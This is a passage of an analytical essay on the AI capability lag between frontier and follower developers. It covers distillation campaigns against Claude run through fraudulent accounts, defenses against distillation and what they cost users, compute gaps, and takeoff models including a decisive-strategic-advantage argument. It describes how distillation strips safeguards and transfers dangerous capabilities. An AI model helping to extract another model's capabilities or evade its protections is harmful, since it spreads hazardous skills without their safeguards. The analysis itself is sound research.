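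If the saving were fourfold (an invented figure within Ho's loose range), a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could train as though it had 40% of the leader's compute. Its disadvantage would shrink from 10 times to 2.5 times. Even that assumes the leader gains nothing from distillation, but leaders distill their own models too.

The amount of data is unlikely to be the obstacle. Ho calculated that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times what DeepSeek used to train the R1 students. The benefit was not necessarily 25 times as large, because a student gains little from more examples of what it can already do.

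Ho gave several reasons for caution. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also look better on popular benchmarks than they are, which could partly explain the longer lags on private tests. And leaders can withhold their best models or offer them only to chosen customers.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

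On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it had traced each campaign to a company with high confidence.

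The companies mostly wanted skills that Claude was unusually good at, including coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A follower can therefore start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, though it still has to train on them.

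Lambert replied the next day that the importance of the copying varied widely between the three. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which he considered enough to improve their models meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind. But Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to the companies' abilities, partly because using another model's outputs well is itself a research problem. Researchers have often found that data from a good teacher makes a student worse.

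Lambert may be a little too dismissive of DeepSeek's share of the exchanges. It equals nearly a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train all the models it distilled from R1, and that could matter for one narrow skill. The comparison is rough, though, because some of those exchanges were grading or rewriting tasks.

By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) counts nearly 200 million exchanges across five of the campaigns. Alibaba alone accounted for over 151 million between May and July, about nine times the February total for all three companies. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 1.5 trillion tokens. Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude's written reasoning to train three versions of Qwen.

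That month the NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), calling distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. They inferred this from the campaigns' size and sophistication. The size shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved their models.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but most of the twelve came out after R1. The list may refer to DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but it can't explain how the original R1 caught up with o1.

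China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This is true of the technique, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove that copying made a difference. In July, the US official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). US agencies repeated the allegation in September. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot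 of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which left very little time to collect data, train on it and complete the steps that follow. Moonshot may well have collected answers from Fable 5, but those answers are more likely to have helped its later models. Older Claude models are much more plausible teachers for Kimi K3.

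### Why copying isn't enough

Most doubts about distillation concern the training that has to follow it. Training on a teacher's reasoning gives a student a useful starting point, but reinforcement learning then builds most of its ability. That stage requires the student's own attempts, which take most of the compute to produce, and a large supply of hard problems with reliable scoring, and the teacher's transcripts can't replace either.

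Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. A few years ago, training on a strong model's answers could take a developer most of the way to the frontier, but it now contributes a smaller share of final performance because developers do much more reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) likewise thinks distillation is a good way to get reasoning started but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

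The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a follower can use the strongest closed model to grade its student's attempts. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, Lambert answers that this would be far too slow and expensive. He recalls one developer using 20 to 40 million attempts in a single training run, and a grader as large as Fable 5 would have to read all of them. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges show that a follower can query a closed model that many times. But Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts as ordinary training text, not as grades, so Lambert's argument seems to hold for now.

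Lambert expects distillation to help most when a follower enters a field where it has almost no data of its own. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems on which American laboratories are far ahead. A few thousand good solutions from a closed model could get a follower's own training started, and he thinks this might gain it a few months in that field. If so, distillation would shorten a follower's lag in particular fields more than its overall lag.

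Anthropic believes that the gains spread further than this. In its experiments, it found that distillation significantly improved coding, long tasks and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. The student models also got better at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, and they did not inherit Claude's safeguards. These wider gains are plausible, since better reasoning helps with nearly everything. But Anthropic published no figures for these results, so outsiders can't compare the improvement with what reinforcement learning would have added anyway.

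A fairly simple experiment would settle how much a follower gains from access to a frontier teacher. Florian Brand, who discussed the question with Lambert, suggests training a follower twice with the same pretraining and reinforcement learning, once with the latest Claude as the teacher and once with an open model two generations older, then comparing the final scores. Brand doesn't expect anyone to publish this, because the developer would have to reveal how it got the distillation data.

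Without that experiment, we have only indirect evidence, which favors the skeptics on the main point. Nobody has caught up with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 by training on their outputs, though any developer could if transcripts were enough. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data. Still, a several-fold reduction in compute would be very valuable to a company short of chips, even one that could eventually manage without it.

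### Can a student pass its teacher?

All three losses are smallest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so imitation alone won't make the student better than the teacher. But developers rarely rely on it alone. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 60% of attempts. If a developer asks for four solutions to each problem and the attempts are independent, at least one will be right for 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97% of the problems. By keeping only the correct solutions, the developer gives the student better examples than the teacher's usual output.

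A student can also learn from several specialists and become broader than any of them, as DeepSeek intended with V4. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student on problems that no teacher has solved. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was at one time ahead of the larger Opus. He believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet well. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass American ones this way, but doesn't rule it out.

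The strongest model is often not the best teacher. According to Lambert and Brand, the best open dataset for teaching reasoning still comes from QwQ-32B, an old open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Many researchers have tried and failed to improve on that dataset using answers from much stronger models, and nobody knows why. Perhaps a student model learns more easily from reasoning that resembles its own. If this pattern is common, followers could do much of their distillation with open-weight teachers, and cutting them off from the newest closed models would hinder them less than it seems.

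### Defenses and what they cost ordinary users

Leaders can make their models' outputs less useful for training, but this also affects honest customers, who get the same outputs. The most common defense is to hide the model's reasoning and show a summary. Google's Gemini used to show its full reasoning, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped this to prevent distillation. Researchers had been using that reasoning in their work, and customers lost a way to check how the model reached an answer.

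Summaries reduce what a student learns, but *The Distillation Game* found that students still gained a fair amount from them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that even this reduction may not last. In its experiments, students trained on summaries that had been expanded back into longer reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning. They ended up about as good as students that had started from the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

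Another defense is to rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that student models learn less from it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse after training on rewritten reasoning than on the original. The rewriting had to be a separate step, because when researchers told the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start, students scored within 3% of normal. Customers who read the reasoning to check an answer would also get the degraded version.

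Results like these depend heavily on how many queries and different prompts the researchers allow the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that the same defense can look strong or weak depending on these limits. A test with low limits is little evidence of how well a defense would work against a company that can send nearly 3 million queries a day, as Alibaba did at its peak.

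The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their answers subtly, but only for customers they suspect of distillation. This protects most users if the suspicions are accurate, but honest customers also ask models to explain their steps, grade answers and generate data, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Suppose one account in a thousand is distilling, and a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about ten honest customers for every distiller, and those honest customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

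Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it says distillers exploited most. Honest students, researchers and small companies now face the same checks. A laboratory can avoid all of these problems by not selling its best model, but then its paying customers can't use it either.

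## What else helps followers catch up, and what holds them back?

A laboratory that stops selling its best model makes that model much harder to distill. But its rivals can still read its papers, hire its researchers, or learn from a press release that something works. They can also invent their own methods and build on models that other developers have released. Whichever route they take, most followers have to make up for having far less compute than the leaders.

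### The compute gap

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) disclosed their compute spending for part of that year when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $180 million in nine months, and Z.ai spent $192 million in six. If each kept up its pace all year, they spent about $620 million together, roughly an eleventh of Anthropic's total.

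Anthropic spent only about seven times as much on research and training as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Running models for customers took 40% of Anthropic's compute budget but only about 11% of theirs. Lambert and Brand say Chinese laboratories keep up partly because none of them has to serve a billion users. But MiniMax and Z.ai are separate companies, and Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much as MiniMax on research compute.

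The leaders' budgets have since grown much larger. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they can't match such budgets from sales.

Chinese developers also have trouble buying chips, largely because of US export controls. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's capacity equals 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will rise to 141,000 in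 early 2028. One site is a poor measure of a whole country, but chip production shows a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese developers have sources of compute besides Huawei. Lambert and Brand think these developers gained a lot of compute in the first half of 2026 through smuggled Nvidia chips and data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Huawei's chips are already useful for running models. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Chips that can run models also help with reinforcement learning, where producing attempts takes most of the compute.

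Training a large model entirely on Chinese chips is harder. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Brand thinks Meituan very likely trained its LongCat model on Chinese chips alone.

### Ho's test

In the Epoch AI essay that also covers distillation, Anson Ho proposes that a method narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones. What a developer can achieve depends on its effective compute, which is its actual compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, a new algorithm that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves it at a tenfold disadvantage. An algorithm that quadruples the follower's efficiency and only doubles the leader's reduces the disadvantage to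 fivefold.

Ho thinks distillation passes this test in part. He is much more doubtful about inventing better methods and copying the leader's ideas.

### Inventing cheaper methods

DeepSeek is the best example of a follower with methods of its own. One of them, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token while it writes, and in a long text that record can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses the record, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

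Another of DeepSeek's methods, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. Older methods often trained a second large model to predict how well an attempt would score, and rewarded attempts that beat the prediction. Instead of a second model's prediction, GRPO uses the average score from several attempts at the same problem. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. After some rescaling, these differences determine what the training reinforces.

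A shortage of compute may encourage inventions like these. A leader that tries an unusual design in a huge training run risks losing far more money if it fails, so it has reason to stick with familiar designs. But inventors also need compute to check that an idea still works at a larger scale, and some ideas, such as the transformer, favor big spenders because they save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Even after adjusting for living costs, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does.

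Ho concludes that companies with more compute probably innovate faster, and the record supports him. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models. And because DeepSeek published its methods, the leaders can use them too. Invention is the only one of Ho's routes that could take a follower past the leader, but it doesn't seem to favor followers in general.

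### Copying ideas

A spillover is knowledge that one developer pays to discover and others use without sharing that cost. Spillovers can happen even when the discoverer publishes very little. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes very accurately, but it described the system only in outline. Within seven months an academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold. The team worked without DeepMind's full method, which was published the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on the main accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much compute.

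The same thing happened on a larger scale after OpenAI announced o1. Several labs produced reasoning models within months, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 with a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Ho heard that Anthropic had a reasoning model working within about two weeks of the announcement. He compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners tried much harder to break once someone had shown it was possible.

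Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, but others move from universities, which have little compute, to companies that have plenty. Published papers may now help the leaders more than the followers. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, while DeepSeek still publishes many of its methods.

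A follower that knows a method works still has to train its own model. If a training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve, even if the follower understood the method on the first day. Followers also usually have to work out many of the details themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the runs that produce finished models take only 12% of research compute at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. Most of the rest goes on experiments and other development work. If copying had made experiments unnecessary, final runs would take a much larger share of the followers' compute. But these figures don't show how many more experiments the followers would have needed if nobody had gone first.

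Ho doubts that spillovers favor the compute-poor by much, since every laboratory can copy every other. But he may be underrating how much followers gain from knowing that something is possible. That knowledge helps only those who haven't done it yet, and the leader has usually done it first. When Lambert wondered aloud why Chinese models cost so little to develop, an engineer at Moonshot replied that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. A follower can skip many of the leader's failed projects without knowing what they were. Lambert also suggests that talent and compute may be cheaper in China, but he doesn't know which explanation is right.

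### Building on another developer's weights

Developers can also build on a model that somebody else has released by training it further, training a new model on its outputs, or borrowing parts of its design. Thinking Machines, the American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, did the last two when it built Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model released in July 2026.

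Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself, on 45 trillion tokens. It then trained the model on text generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Sebastian Raschka, summarizing the company's account, notes that this was only the first step after pretraining. Most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Inkling also uses the mixture-of-experts design from DeepSeek-V3, according to Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*. This design divides much of the network into "experts" and uses only a few for each token, which saves compute.

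In Thinking Machines' own tests, Inkling was about level with its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on science questions (87% against 88%) and clearly better on a set of command-line tasks (64% against 51%). But it was still far from the frontier on the command-line tasks, where Fable 5 scored 85% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 83%.

Kimi K2.5 was attractive partly because the company was allowed to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that American developers therefore learn from American frontier models indirectly, if Chinese companies distill those models and publish the results. Sequoia invests in the industry, but developers do rely on Chinese models. The share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026.

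This route passes Ho's test because open weights help developers whose models are weaker than the open ones, while the leader can learn little from a weaker model. But open weights can't bring anyone close to the frontier unless the best open model is already close to it. They mostly help weaker developers catch up with stronger followers.

Large models may also spread more slowly than small ones. Brand says that just loading Kimi K3 takes a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Lambert thinks other companies could need an extra month to adapt such a model and run it at scale.

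### Falling costs help everyone

Even without any of these routes, a follower with a fixed budget can build better models each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such declines to cheaper computation and better algorithms. If a developer spends i dollars, the hardware turns them into f_h(i) operations, and the algorithm turns those into performance:

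p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, with two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance. Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of training data a model needs.

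To see the effects together, suppose a developer's score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and costs fall tenfold every 20 months. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes a similar cost trend. Alder, Birch and a university group called Cedar each keep their spending constant.

| Developer | Spending per model | Score at the start | After 20 months | After 40 months |
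|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $1 billion | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Birch | $100 million | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Cedar | $10 million | 60 | 80 | 100 |

The price of a score of 100 falls from $1 billion to $10 million, so even Cedar eventually reaches it (the access effect). Over the same period, the score Alder gets for $1 billion rises from 100 to 140 (the performance effect). Everyone improves, but Birch stays 20 points and 20 months behind Alder.

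In this simple model, a follower's lag depends on how much less it spends and how fast effective compute grows:

lag in years = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

With constant budgets, effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year, and a tenfold spending gap gives a lag of 1.7 years. But budgets have grown too. If Alder and Birch both raise their spending 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and the same spending gap gives a lag of only ten or eleven months.

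That is close to the longer lags measured on private tests, so it's not very surprising that followers with a tenth of the compute are only months behind. A six-month lag would correspond to a spending gap of less than fourfold, so distillation, spillovers and better methods would have to make up the difference. This calculation is rough because the growth rates come from older trends and followers may not be able to raise their budgets as fast as leaders.

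If Alder alone raises its spending, after 20 months it would be 39 points ahead of Birch instead of 20 points. Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest investors have in fact raised their spending faster than others and can also keep their best algorithms to themselves.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach and colleagues start from the same falling costs and conclude that developers with small budgets, whom they call meek, will nearly catch up. Their argument rests on diminishing returns. They measure a model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and use a published scaling law that relates loss to effective compute C:

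L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Halving the rest takes almost 90 times as much compute.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a model with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. After t years, the small developer's loss exceeds the leader's by about

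0.85 × [3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)].

This difference is 0.12 after one year and peaks at about 0.20 a little after the third. It then falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, and to 0.01 after twenty. It falls because the leader, though still improving, has less and less room to improve.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared cheap models with the best ones on a benchmark and found that scores had converged remarkably. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the difference looked constant or growing, though they called those data inconclusive.

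### What the two arguments disagree about

Whether followers catch up depends mainly on whether the performance we care about has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead as long as extra performance is worth something. They accept that a ceiling would let others catch up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. Gundlach and colleagues use a measure with a built-in ceiling, since loss can't fall below 1.7.

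A year later the same MIT group made the condition precise. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suppose that the follower's effective compute multiplies by a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. On a performance measure P, the two converge if

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0

as t grows. They prove that this always happens when P has an upper limit. When P has no limit and grows smoothly, it happens only if P grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extraordinarily slow. Alder's score in the table rises in proportion to log C, so a leader whose spending grows faster would pull away forever on that scale.

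Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right, and each step fails with a small probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps. A follower that fails 1% of steps can do tasks of 69 steps, while a leader that fails 0.5% can do 139. If both cut their failure rates tenfold, the gap in their success rates per step shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05. But the gap in task length grows tenfold, because the follower can now do 693 steps and the leader 1,386.

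Which measure matters depends on the use. A cheap phone can beat any human at chess, so a bigger computer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans. But when two AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, a slight advantage can be worth a lot. Brand sees a similar split in today's market, where the best open and closed models are both good enough for a lot of ordinary coding, but finding new drugs or mathematical proofs still depends on the very best models.

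For takeoff as a whole, measures without a ceiling seem more appropriate. The ceiling in the convergence argument is the limit on predicting human text, whereas takeoff is about systems that go far beyond human experts. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies once AI systems learn from their own attempts rather than from human writing. Some abilities do have a natural threshold, though. If a model only has to be good enough to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the access effect matters more than who is ahead.

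Even where convergence happens, it may come too late to matter. The difference grows before it shrinks, and a takeoff could end while it is still growing. Secret algorithms would delay convergence further, although Fogelson and colleagues point out that secrecy can't prevent it on a measure with a ceiling unless shared progress stops completely.

### Why developers open or close their models

The open-weight lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their weights, and they often change their minds. In a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for publishing weights because open models protect privacy, become safer through outside scrutiny, and improve with help from other developers. By April 2026 Meta had released Muse Spark as a closed model, but said it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

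Other companies have moved toward releasing weights. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing the success of DeepSeek-R1 as a reason. Amazon sold its Nova models only as a service before it published Ergo's weights. From mid-2024, Alibaba released most Qwen models openly but kept the best ones closed. In July 2026, it announced that its next big model would be open-weight. Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open source around the same time.

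Moonshot said in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that it was publishing to speed up the research community's progress toward general AI agents. Companies also have commercial reasons to release weights. Alibaba's small open models bring developers to its cloud business, and Thinking Machines sells a service for customizing models, so both can earn money from weights they give away. A company that makes most of its money by selling access to its best model has much more to lose by releasing its weights.

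Whether followers can use a model depends on its license as well as its weights. Tencent used to bar people in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from using its models, but it released a recent one under a standard license without those restrictions, while MiniMax has made its licenses more restrictive. Chinese officials have also discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including some not yet released, according to a Reuters report cited by Sequoia.

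Decisions like these can change the open-weight lag immediately. Muse Spark came out about two months behind the frontier, when open-weight models averaged four. If Meta had published the weights, the open-weight lag would have shrunk, although no developer had become better at building models. If Moonshot, Z.ai and the other Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow, even if their models stayed as close to the frontier.

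## Does a short lag keep actors close together when progress accelerates?

A follower can keep its lag constant throughout a takeoff and still end up far behind in capability. The gap on any date is the progress the leader made during the lag, so with a constant lag, the gap grows whenever the leader speeds up. To keep the gap steady, the follower would have to halve its lag each time the leader's pace doubled.

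Epoch AI's frontier scores give a small example of the same lag producing a wider gap. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI when it came out in August 2025, and the best score four months earlier was 144.6. GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 158.6 in March 2026, and the best score four months earlier was 150.3. A follower exactly four months behind would have trailed by 5.4 points on the first date and 8.3 on the second. Two dates can't establish a trend, though, because most of these scores are uncertain by two points or more in either direction and the gap jumps whenever a strong model comes out.

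### A takeoff worked through month by month

The gap grows much more if AI speeds up its own development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, capability (F) takes 18 months to rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

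Progress accelerates for two reasons. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. Better models also help more with research, which makes each unit of research capacity ten times as productive at F = 1 as at F = 0. Together these give

rate of progress = b × 10^F × 2^(t/12),

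where t is in months and b is a constant. Solving this for a path that starts at 0 and reaches 1 at month 18 gives

10^(−F) = 1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1).

At month 14, for example, 2^(14/12) is about 2.245, so 10^(−F) is 0.387 and F is 0.41. The path reaches its halfway point at about month 15 and covers the second half in the last three months.

Now suppose that Alder, the invented leader, follows this path and Birch follows the same path four months later.

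| Month | Alder's level | Birch's level | Gap | Research productivity, Alder's models ÷ Birch's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 3.9 |

These gaps come from putting a four-month lag into Gan's equation, and Gan's paper doesn't calculate them. Gan also describes the numbers behind the equation as illustrative, so the table shows how a lag can turn into a gap but isn't a forecast.

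Birch is four months behind Alder in every row, but the gap grows about eightfold. To be only 0.07 behind at month 18, Birch would have to cut its lag to about a week. When progress is steady, the gap can be calculated by multiplying the lag by Alder's current pace. Here, that would give a gap of 1.4 at month 18, on a scale that ends at 1. The calculation overestimates the gap because Alder was much slower at the start of those four months than at the end.

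Most of the widening comes from AI's help with research. If better models didn't make research more productive, and the takeoff still lasted 18 months, growing compute alone would double the gap from 0.16 at month 6 to 0.32 at month 18, instead of increasing it eightfold. The exact gaps also depend on how Gan chose to measure capability. The last column means more in practice, though it assumes that research becomes ten times as productive.

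### How short a lead could be decisive?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo asked how short a lead could be and still give one AI project the ability to take over the world. He accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still put the chance that a single project would gain that ability at 30% or more.

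Kokotajlo argues from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He guessed, at odds of roughly nine to one, that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of about 1910. On this view, a 30-year lead would have been decisive at several times in the last 300 years, but no country was ever that far ahead of its rivals. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it becomes 100 times faster, about four months should be.

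Kokotajlo thought an AI project could get such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, so it would not have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than the technology because they depend on people and institutions. He also expected investors to support a project that sold nothing for several years, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind.

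He sketches a scenario in which the leading companies "go quiet" and a one-year lead shrinks to six months midway through takeoff. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, however, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Much of that range falls short of the 30 years his argument requires, so progress would have to be faster still by then.

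The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks. If the Germany of 1939 had faced the world of 1910, its army might soon have run short of fuel and parts, because it relied on foreign suppliers and industries that did not exist yet. The comparison involves a whole country that is 30 years ahead, which is very different from a country with one company that far ahead.

Another objection is that a company that sells its technology can spend the income on more compute, so a secretive rival should fall behind, especially in an economy growing so fast that last year's rich investors can no longer afford this year's research. This is a good argument against selling nothing, but a company can sell a model's answers and keep the weights and methods private, as the leading laboratories do now, though rivals can copy some of the model's capability by training on its answers (distillation). A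 further objection is that rivals could form a coalition and pool their discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that such coalitions would be difficult to organize, and that a successful one would be a single project with a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo raised the most serious objection himself, writing in his later review that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its nearest rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. A lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, unless the leader's stock of secret ideas grows just as fast.

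Kokotajlo compared two developers that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters three seconds after the other, it stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows. Birch's position in the table is like this. In the same analogy, public research, which everyone can use, is a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time between the cars shrinks sharply.

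He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He was somewhat surprised that Christiano accepted this possibility for major nations, though not for companies.

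A commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and said there was probably a better model that used ideas. The commenter seems right, since a developer's power on a given day depends on what its models can do, not on when a rival will match them. Gaps may therefore not close despite the flaw in the original argument, and their size depends heavily on how much progress is private.

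### Is progress accelerating?

All of this matters much less if progress is steady. In November 2026, OpenAI published a long record of how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers share this measure and use it to agree on safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

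OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Log-perplexity is the same text loss that a student model minimizes in distillation, averaged per token, so lower is better. The models had been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

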